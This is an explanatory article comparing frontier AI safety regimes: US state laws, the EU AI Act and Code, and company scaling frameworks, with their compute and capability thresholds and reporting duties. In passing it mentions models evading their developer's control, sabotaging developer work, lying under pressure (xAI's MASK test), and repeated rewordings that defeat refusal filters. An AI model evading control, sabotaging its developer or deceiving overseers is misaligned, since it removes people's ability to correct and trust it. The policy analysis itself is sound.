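# Safety regimes for frontier AI models: evaluation thresholds, pre-deployment testing, monitoring and incident reporting

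## What a frontier-model safety regime is

A frontier-model safety regime is a set of duties meant to keep the most capable AI models from causing severe harm, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a large cyberattack that no human directs. Companies began to impose such duties on themselves in 2023. Some then accepted them together in a voluntary agreement, and the European Union and three US states have since written them into law. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic is subject to several regimes at once, but their requirements are largely the same: the company must work out whether the rules cover a model, test it for dangerous abilities, decide how to release it, monitor its use, and report serious failures.

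### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Nobody can measure a model's capability before it exists, so laws usually rely on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that training takes. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training run and any later training that the developer adds to it. The threshold is a running total, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), in one place mistakenly expands FLOP as operations "per second".

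A capability evaluation tests what a model can do in a dangerous field such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. A careless test can make the model seem less capable than it is, so the result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort to draw out the model's full ability. Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to keep dangerous abilities from causing harm. They include filters on the model's answers, limits on who gets access, and security around the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training, which a thief could copy to run the model).

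Developers tie these together in a safety framework, a document that sets out how they assess severe risks, which safeguards follow from the results, and who decides. It is called a "frontier AI framework" in SB 53, a Responsible Scaling Policy at Anthropic, and a Preparedness Framework at OpenAI.

SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to a third party mainly for testing does not count. Internal use is use inside the company that made the model, often before any public release. Internal use needs a separate term because a model that writes code or runs experiments for its developer can do damage before it is deployed.

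### Six steps from coverage to incident report

Coverage determines which developers and models the duties apply to. It is meant to put the burden on the few companies whose models could plausibly cause a catastrophe. SB 53's opening findings, for example, include the wish to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A compute threshold is a crude way to identify those companies, but a developer can estimate the compute before training starts and so know early which rules will apply.

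A capability threshold describes a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Writing thresholds in advance settles the consequences of reaching them before a finished model and a launch date make that decision harder. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), commissioned by California's governor, quotes an example from Anthropic. In early 2025 the company required a stricter tier of safeguards, ASL-3, for any model that could give people with only a basic technical background significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

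Developers evaluate a model to find out whether it has reached such a threshold, but the results are often unclear. Bommasani and colleagues report that Anthropic added safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, even though testing had not shown the model to be dangerous.

That was already part of the fourth step, the release decision, in which the developer weighs the test results against its safeguards. It may release the model, restrict it or hold it back. Under SB 53 the company makes this decision without needing official approval, and publishes a transparency report no later than the release. The European procedure involves the authority slightly earlier. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and has compared the frontier AI laws, a developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice must send a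 model report to the European AI Office before placing the model on the European market.

Monitoring exists because tests before release miss problems and people use released models in ways the developer did not try. It also covers internal use. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in its analysis that the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment, and that the public learns nothing from release reports about models a company keeps to itself. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks they find in their internal use of models.

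Finally, companies file incident reports to notify an authority of failures so that it can act on them. An authority that receives reports from every company can notice patterns that a single company, seeing only its own failures, could miss. The Assembly committee hoped the authority could do so before small harms grew into catastrophes.

The early steps are common to more regimes than the later ones. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine frameworks: six state bills (one of which failed long ago), the EU's Code, an international set of company commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine included four duties: to have a safety framework, to publish at least part of it, to assess risks and to mitigate them. Incident reporting was common in the legislation but much less so in what companies had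 offered voluntarily.

### The regimes and their dates

Seven regimes, or groups of arrangements, matter to frontier developers in late 2026. The New York and Illinois laws have been enacted, but their duties have not yet taken effect.

| Regime | Legal force | Date of effect | Supervising body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Voluntary in origin; binding where a state law makes them so | From 2023, company by company | The company; the state where a law applies |
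| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Voluntary | May 2024 | None |
| EU AI Act with its Code of Practice | The Act is law; the Code is an optional way to show compliance | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | European AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Law | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law | 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General |
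| Illinois' SB 315 | Law | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| US federal arrangements | Voluntary testing agreements; executive order on voluntary access before release | Agreements widened in 2026; order of June 2026 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for the testing agreements |

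The EU's Code of Practice and the Seoul commitments are both voluntary, but a company that declines to sign the Code must still comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the Code. Meta declined, and METR notes that a company that does so must demonstrate its compliance by other adequate means. By contrast, a company that broke its Seoul commitments faced only embarrassment.

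The federal arrangements are of the Seoul type, but they also include a government testing laboratory. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests models before release under agreements with individual companies. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to CSIS, after Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model that April, the White House briefly explored a government review before release for the most capable systems, but in June it settled for an order that lets companies offer early access voluntarily. The government did use compulsion once that month, when it barred non-US citizens from two Anthropic models through export controls.

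### How company policy became law

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with the first version of its Preparedness Framework. Under a scaling policy, a company may continue building more powerful models only while its safeguards keep pace with the models' capabilities. That autumn, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used a compute threshold to identify the models of most concern. The next administration dropped the order, but CSIS finds that its threshold is still the reference point for most of the state bills.

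In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, companies from several continents agreed to publish frameworks of this kind. The commitments now have 20 signatories. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Publishing one had become usual among the largest American developers, but six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not done so. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document dealt with AI that runs on its devices.

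California's legislature tried to go much further that year with SB 1047, which would have created a state Board of Frontier Models, required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with the bill's author that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he asked for rules better grounded in evidence.

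The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published on 17 June 2025, answered that request. Newsom had made the request to Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their group took no position on any particular bill. It started from the "evidence dilemma", a term it took from the International AI Safety Report. Rules based on thin evidence may turn out useless, but a state that waits for strong evidence may wait too long. To address this, Bommasani and colleagues proposed choosing policies that themselves produce evidence. If developers must disclose their tests, protect whistleblowers, admit outside evaluators and report harmful events, legislators will know more when they next have to decide.

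The group also took a broad view of what counts as evidence. It argued that people can predict the enormous damage a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode, so modelling, simulations and historical comparisons should count as evidence alongside harms that have already happened. Its historical cases supported disclosure with independent checks. Tobacco companies had suppressed research into smoking, and energy companies had documented climate risks internally while the public debate went on without that knowledge. The group did not attribute the same motives to AI developers. Its motto was "trust but verify", by which it meant that independent parties should examine companies' safety claims.

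SB 53 follows the first half of that motto more fully than the second. Its findings repeat word for word one of the report's eight principles, on building "a robust and transparent evidence environment". The law requires disclosure and incident reports, and it protects whistleblowers. An earlier draft would also have required independent audits from 2030, but this was removed to meet opponents' objections. The law keeps the SB 1047 compute threshold that had troubled Newsom, with an annual review of the definitions from 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* records that Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and presented it as a blueprint for other states.

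New York and Illinois followed California with similar laws. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closes its findings with a sentence almost identical to one in SB 53, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines catastrophic risk in the same words as California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* treats the framework duties in New York and California as identical, whereas METR reads New York's as more detailed. Illinois added the annual audit that California had dropped. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws together set a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their models in those states as well as elsewhere.

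These regimes drew on the companies' own documents, and the Californian legislature was open about it. In its findings, the legislature describes published frameworks as a best practice that the major developers had already established voluntarily, and justifies a law on the grounds that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. CSIS traces the agreement among regimes to a small circle of people and firms, so it isn't independent confirmation that their measures work. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California Report, was also vice-chair of a working group on the EU's Code of Practice, and the same handful of developers commented on nearly every text. The measures that survived were those all the participants could accept, and CSIS calls the result a minimum common denominator.

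### What becomes binding, and what a text cannot settle

Company frameworks were statements of intent in 2023, and the largest change SB 53 made was to make them legally enforceable. A large frontier developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in annual revenue including affiliates, must write a framework, publish it and comply with it. If it breaks its own framework, the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty.

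The developer still decides what its framework commits it to. The law lists ten topics that a framework must address, from capability thresholds to internal use, but sets no standard for any of them, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged. The developer can also revise its framework, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A strict framework is easier to violate than a modest one, so a cautious legal department has some reason to prefer a modest one.

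Any judgement on whether these regimes work has to start from their texts, because only the text shows what a developer owed, to whom and by when. Those terms are needed to distinguish a breach of duty from merely disappointing conduct. Checking compliance also requires evidence of what developers did, and in California much of that evidence is not public. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk are exempt from the state's public records law, and the first anonymised digest of incidents is not due until 2027. Perfect compliance would not prove that the duties reduce risk either. METR points out that even the Illinois audit will check whether a developer followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe.

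## Which developers, models and harms the rules cover

CSIS compared the measures in nine frameworks as of June 2026 and found more agreement on what a developer must do than on which developers, models and harms the rules cover. The nine share four basic duties, from writing a safety framework to mitigating risks. They differ on which businesses bear those duties, how large a model has to be to be covered, which risks count, and how much harm makes a risk catastrophic.

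This kind of tally shows whether a text includes a measure, but not how demanding the measure is. The sample also leans towards American legislation. Its six state bills include the vetoed SB 1047 and two, from Michigan and Massachusetts, that had not passed. CSIS chose Anthropic's proposal over the frameworks companies apply to themselves because it appeared while the state bills were under discussion. The agreement between the texts therefore partly reflects how CSIS selected them. The differences in scope are more reliable, because anyone can check them against the definitions in the laws.

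### Compute and revenue thresholds

The EU AI Act imposes its heaviest duties only on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. Developers of models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations normally need only technical documentation and a copyright policy.

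The Commission can correct the presumption for models on either side of the threshold. A developer may contest it when notifying the Commission of the model, but needs "sufficiently substantiated arguments", according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. Those arguments must rest on what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a less advanced model may still pose systemic risk because of its reach, how easily it scales, or its scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out longer tasks.

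California, New York and Illinois set their threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and make it part of the definition of a frontier model. A general-purpose model above the threshold is a frontier model even if its developer can show that it is harmless, and a dangerous model below it is not. None of the three laws has a procedure for exempting or designating an individual model.

The state laws then divide frontier developers by revenue, counting those above $500 million in the preceding calendar year as large. Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that smaller frontier developers still have some duties. They must publish a basic transparency report that gives, for example, a model's release date and intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers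 must write a framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments and send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state. In California and New York, the civil penalties also apply only to large developers, so the smaller developers' duties have little force.

Revenue is an odd measure of a company's ability to build a dangerous model. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and few customers could train a model with far more than 10²⁶ operations and stay in the lighter tier until the year after its sales passed $500 million. New York first defined large developers by compute, but an amendment replaced that definition with California's revenue test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster reads the change as narrowing the group of developers with additional obligations.

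New York kept two limits that California lacks. Its law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts the state's accredited universities when they do academic research on AI. The first limit will rarely matter for commercial models available in New York.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also starts from training compute, and its enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, contain no compute threshold. Whatever the model's capability, they apply to services that generate content for the public in mainland China and exclude organisations that develop or use such systems without offering them to that public.

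### When a model enters each regime

A developer might plan to use 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training, in which a model first learns from a very large body of data. It might then use 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. The total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

The model passes the EU threshold one eighth of the way through pre-training. The developer may have to act before then, because Article 52's two-week deadline runs from when the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". A developer that has already reserved the computers for a run of 8 × 10²⁵ operations knows before the run begins that the model will meet the condition.

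At the end of pre-training, the model is still a fifth below the American threshold. The state laws count later training as well as the original run, so the model crosses the threshold after another 2 × 10²⁵ operations, two thirds of the way through reinforcement learning. If the laws counted only the original run, they would never cover this model, and a developer could avoid them by stopping pre-training early and doing the rest of the work later.

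A developer can qualify as a frontier developer before its model qualifies as a frontier model. California's SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, defines a frontier developer as someone who has started training a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" the required compute. If the company planned both stages from the start, the law applies to it from the first day of training. New York uses the same wording. The Illinois General Assembly left out the reference to intention, so a developer there can more easily argue that its duties begin only when its running total of compute passes 10²⁶ operations.

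Suppose the company also releases an early version straight after pre-training. That version has used 8 × 10²⁵ operations, too few to make it a frontier model under California's rules, so the state requires no transparency report for it. The EU rules already apply to it in full. The state duties apply when the company later releases the version with all its reinforcement learning.

All of this assumes that one company does all the training. If one company publishes the weights of a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and another trains it further with 3 × 10²⁵, the total exceeds the American threshold of 10²⁶. But California and New York define a frontier developer by the compute it "has used, or intends to use", and neither company has used 10²⁶. On one reading, the model is a frontier model but neither company is a frontier developer. The three laws don't address this case directly.

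The state laws clearly exclude most businesses that work with other companies' models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists companies that only use, license or host such models, or build applications on them, among those excluded. The EU goes a little further by placing light transparency duties on those who fine-tune a model. SB 1047 would have gone much further by placing duties on the operators of large computing clusters. Illinois's law also covers the auditors that large developers must hire.

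### How many models are above the lines

At least three models were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, contrary to some commentary from 2025. CSIS takes this count from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates training compute. In May 2026, Epoch listed xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 above 10²⁶, and about fifteen models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. By these estimates, the EU's strictest tier covers roughly six times as many models as the American laws.

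METR names Google and Anthropic, as well as xAI and OpenAI, among the developers that the state laws govern. Its list is a safer guide than CSIS's conclusion that SB 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. The legal duty depends on how much compute a developer actually used, which Epoch has to estimate from outside the companies. Developers of recent models often publish too little for a good estimate, so a model's absence from Epoch's count is weak evidence that it is below the compute threshold.

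### The risks that count

The lists of risks overlap on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. METR lists four risks that signatories of the EU Code must assess, and the state laws use the same definition of catastrophic risk.

| Risk | EU Code of Practice | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Included | Expert-level help in creating or releasing one |
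| Cyberattack | Included | Only with no meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Included | Model evades the control of its developer or user |
| Murder, assault, extortion or theft by the model | Not listed separately | Only with no meaningful human oversight |
| Harmful manipulation | Included | Not included |

The cyberattack clause in the American state laws does not cover an attack in which people direct each step, whatever the damage. It would not apply, for example, if members of a criminal group directed a model throughout as it found and exploited software flaws. Such misuse was a large part of the worry about Anthropic's Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities. Developers may address human-directed attacks in their frameworks, but the state laws do not require them to.

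The state definition also excludes information from a model that people could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). It excludes lawful activity of the federal government too, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. The exclusion for public information matters most for biological risk, where a developer may argue that the model only repeated a textbook. That argument is weaker when the model selected and explained scattered material for a user who could not have put it together alone, because a textbook does not offer that in "substantially similar form".

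Harmful manipulation is the clearest addition in the EU Code. A model that ran a large covert campaign to change how people vote would raise a risk that the Code lists, but none in the American definition unless it also, for instance, escaped its developer's control. CSIS also counts fundamental rights among the Code's societal risks, but manipulation is the only societal risk among the four that METR lists.

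### How much harm is enough

Under the state laws, a risk is catastrophic only if the model could contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death of or serious injury to more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. Either outcome is sufficient under the statutes, although CSIS in places joins the casualty and damage figures with "and". Serious injuries count alongside deaths, so an attack that badly injured 60 people and killed nobody would qualify. The single-incident requirement narrows the definition. Ten thousand separate thefts of $200,000 each would total $2 billion, but a developer could argue that no one incident reached the limit. New York's law also doesn't count a fall in share value as damage.

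The EU sets no comparable number. METR summarises the EU's test for systemic risk as "significant impact", and the European Commission's examples include harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale, neither of which has to cause physical injury.

CSIS compares the American figures with the EU's list of serious incidents to show how far apart the two sides are. The list includes the death of one person, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The comparison is inexact because the list determines which events a developer must report after they happen, while the American figures determine which risks it must assess in advance. But the practical difference is large. If a model permanently disabled a town's water system, causing $300 million in damage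 and hurting few people, the event would be on the EU list but well below the American figures.

### Where compute fails as a measure

In January 2025, a few months after Newsom's warning about smaller models, the Chinese company DeepSeek gave legislators a concrete example by releasing R1, a model that reportedly cost only $6 million. CSIS notes that the training behind it seems to have cost much more.

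Two states drafted rules with such models in mind. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, if the compute cost at least $5 million. New York's legislators removed that provision. CSIS objects that a rule tied to one technique fails as soon as developers find another way to make small models powerful. Michigan's bill would cover a developer that spent over $5 million in compute on a model and over $100 million on its models in the previous 12 months. That total could include the many experiments that precede a cheap final training run.

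Training compute also leaves out the computation a model performs when someone uses it. Many recent models solve harder problems when given more time, and users can add tools that extend what a model can do, but neither changes the number of operations in training. This is a serious gap for open models, because the developer has little control over what others add once the weights are public.

The argument for a compute threshold is that developers can know early how much compute a model will use. Recital 112 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, gives this as the reason for prompt notification, since training takes considerable planning, including the "upfront allocation of compute resources". Compute is therefore a reasonable way to decide which developers must run the tests, as long as nobody treats a figure below the threshold as proof of safety.

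A compute threshold can also become outdated. Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations may become common while the dangerous ones use 10²⁷, or more efficient training may give models well below the threshold the same abilities. The EU can address the second problem model by model. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk, but said only that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". An earlier draft would have had the Attorney General alert the legislature to such developers, but covering them would still have required a new statute.

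California retains only an annual review. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets out the criteria for the first one, due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider how early a developer can tell that the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute threshold is simple and lets developers tell early whether they are covered, but it is hard for outsiders to verify because only the developer has the full record of a training run. New York will partly address this problem from 2027, when, as Gluck notes, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement and the state will publish a list of those that have filed.

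## Capability thresholds and the events that trigger an evaluation

Most safety frameworks require developers to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a described ability. A compute threshold can bring a model under a regime, but it cannot determine which safeguards the model needs.

### The parts of the conditional rule

The rule starts from a threat scenario, a plausible way a model could contribute to a catastrophe. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, a person with basic scientific training makes a known biological weapon with a model's help. The threshold sets how much help is too much. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which quotes and compares the frameworks of twelve companies, gives OpenAI's threshold as "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to such a novice, meaning help beyond what the person could have got from the tools available in 2021.

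Developers can't directly observe whether a model has reached a threshold like this, so they need an indirect test. Experts might grade the model's answers to hard biology questions. The developer might also run an uplift trial, which compares how far novices get with and without the model. If the developer concludes that the model has reached the threshold, it must add the safeguards. OpenAI's "High" thresholds require safeguards against misuse before deployment. Its "Critical" thresholds also require safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release the model.

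Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the evidence is strong enough and the safeguards adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose independent trustees elect part of the board. The board and the trust have to approve the risk assessment only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway.

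The rule has become less strict at Anthropic, the company that introduced it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, that pledge dates back to the original policy and included pausing if necessary. Since February 2026, the policy has instead set out the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt at each threshold, along with stricter recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

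The baseline for comparison also affects how strict a threshold is. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's higher threshold for biological weapons assumes access only to the best AI models of 2023. These baselines stay fixed as technology improves. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so a model that crosses the threshold might no longer cross it after a competitor releases a similar one, even though its abilities are the same.

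### Thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's thresholds in this table come from version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since 8 July 2026. The others come from version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as METR quoted them in December 2025.

| Field | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | CB-1: significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. CB-2: a substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop novel ones | High: meaningful help for novices to create known threats. Critical: an expert can develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or the model can complete the production process without people | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
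| Cyberattack | No threshold | High: automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automated discovery and use of software flaws. Critical: the same kind of work against hardened targets with little or no human direction | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | The model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | High: as useful as a strong mid-career engineering assistant for every researcher. Critical: fully automated AI research | AI use makes progress substantially faster than in the past, or the model could replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at similar cost |

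Anthropic and OpenAI set almost the same lower threshold for biological weapons. Both companies describe a person with basic training and a weapon that already exists. Anthropic's higher threshold involves a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, and a weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to expected harm, which is closer to what a regulator cares about. Expected harm depends on what the model can do, but also on how many people might attempt an attack and how often they would succeed, which biology tests alone cannot measure.

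Developers differ on whether their thresholds cover radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's threshold includes them, while OpenAI lists them as an area for further research. Anthropic's thresholds covered them until the rewrite in February 2026 and now cover only chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic's scaling policy has no cyberattack threshold, although the company tests its models' cyber abilities and restricts their use. The 2025 version listed cyber operations as a capability that needed more investigation and noted that similar abilities could help defenders. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic redirects most cybersecurity tasks sent to its newest Opus model to an older one, Opus 4.8. The policy has no threshold for when Anthropic must impose this restriction or may lift it.

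Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for AI research measure the speed of progress differently. Anthropic illustrates a normal year with a threefold increase in compute and a threefold improvement in algorithmic efficiency, or a ninefold "effective scaleup". Its threshold concerns a doubling of this rate, which would fit two such years into one and produce a scale-up of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. One way to meet OpenAI's Critical threshold is for the company to make a generation's worth of improvement in one fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. With Anthropic's illustrative numbers, five years of progress in one would be a scale-up of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold. If AI tripled the speed of progress, Anthropic's threshold could be met while this part of OpenAI's was still far off.

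Version 3.4 narrowed Anthropic's speed test so that it is not met if overall progress holds steady or slows, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic argues that a steady trend could simply continue, and it wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. But AI systems could be doing most of the work that sustains progress without meeting the speed test, and only the test of whether they could replace the research staff would then apply. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

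Anthropic also used to have a lower threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". The company published its rewritten policy two weeks later, and the current version has no entry-level threshold. It still requires an account of why the model would not sabotage its developer's work, which was much of what reaching the old threshold required. That account is now due when an AI system has enough access, autonomy and capacity for deception to make serious sabotage plausible.

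### Meta's outcomes and xAI's benchmark scores

Meta starts from the outcomes it wants to prevent and lists the threat scenarios that could produce them. These include the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network and widespread economic damage from fraud, in which a model builds a victim's trust over a long exchange and then handles the money. If a model would uniquely enable such a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk, the company stops development. Meta has no separate threshold for AI research, but when it tests a model's other dangerous abilities, it considers how automated research could strengthen them.

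xAI sets numerical limits on how its systems behave. It worked with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio on a set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and will deploy a system only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones. For loss of control, xAI uses MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The dishonesty rate must stay below 1 in 2.

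Scores like these leave less room for argument than a phrase such as "meaningful uplift". But the biology limit measures how well the system refuses, whereas most thresholds describe what the model can do. A model could become far better at designing weapons and still pass if its filters still worked. The limit therefore doesn't test when the underlying model has become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.

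xAI's limits are also lenient. A model that lied in 49% of the MASK cases would pass. A model with a 4% chance of answering each rewording of a restricted biology question would also pass, but if attempts were independent, someone who tried 20 rewordings would have a 56% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, so this only illustrates that a persistent user's chance of getting an answer can be much higher than the average rate.

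xAI has not set a numerical limit for cyberattacks. It relies on outside assessments that rated its models as less capable than a human professional, and on its basic policy of refusing harmful requests.

### What twelve companies have in common

METR looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks published by December 2025. Only safeguards at deployment, accountability and a process for updating the framework appeared in all twelve.

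| Element | Companies, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards at deployment | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| Process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation during tests | 7 |

Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds, so the conditional rule is common but not universal. Six companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group. Only xAI and the coding start-up Magic have thresholds but no commitment to full elicitation, and METR singles out both for relying heavily on benchmarks. This combination is weak because benchmark scores depend so much on elicitation.

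Biological weapons and cyberattack appear in some form in eleven of the frameworks each. Automated AI research appears as a threat in only six.

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, so it was partly checking how far companies had adopted its own proposal. Its tally records whether a policy includes an element, regardless of how strong that element is. METR counts Anthropic among the companies with both halting conditions based on its 2025 policy, which was in place before Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause.

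### What the laws require of a threshold

SB 53 sets no standard for capability thresholds, so the developer decides how many to have, where to set them and which tests to use. New York and Illinois also leave the thresholds to the developer. A company could set its threshold for biological weapons at CB-1, at CB-2 or beyond both, and still comply if it described its approach and followed it.

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk they identify. They must define the tiers in terms of what a model can do, and may add other measures such as how it tends to behave. There must be at least one tier the model has not yet reached, so a developer whose model reaches its highest tier has to define another. Signatories also need acceptance criteria, which explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The Code sets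 no common level for any tier, so two signatories can set theirs at different levels.

These rules expose gaps in the company frameworks. The Code requires signatories to assess risks including cyberattacks, so Anthropic, a signatory, needs a cyber tier, which its scaling policy lacks. The company uses separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond the policy. xAI also signed, but its limit on answers to restricted questions measures refusals, so it would be hard to present as a capability tier.

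### What starts an evaluation

A threshold has no effect until someone checks whether a model has reached it. According to METR, developers typically evaluate models during training, before deployment and after deployment. Regimes differ in which events trigger a new assessment or report.

| Event | Duties it starts |
|---|---|
| New model | EU Code: a model report before the model goes on the market. California: a transparency report no later than release |
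| Substantial modification | California: a new transparency report. The developer's framework explains what it considers substantial |
| More training compute | EU: systemic-risk duties above 10²⁵ operations. US state laws: frontier-model duties above 10²⁶ |
| Greater capability | Anthropic: a published risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed |
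| Elapsed time | Anthropic: a Risk Report every three to six months. California: a review of the framework at least once a year |
| Internal use | Anthropic: a published analysis if an internal model poses significantly greater risks. California: regular summaries of internal risks to the state |
| New evidence after release | EU: the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk after an alert from its scientific panel |

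The Californian events trigger a duty to publish, review or report. Whether the developer must also run new tests depends on its own framework.

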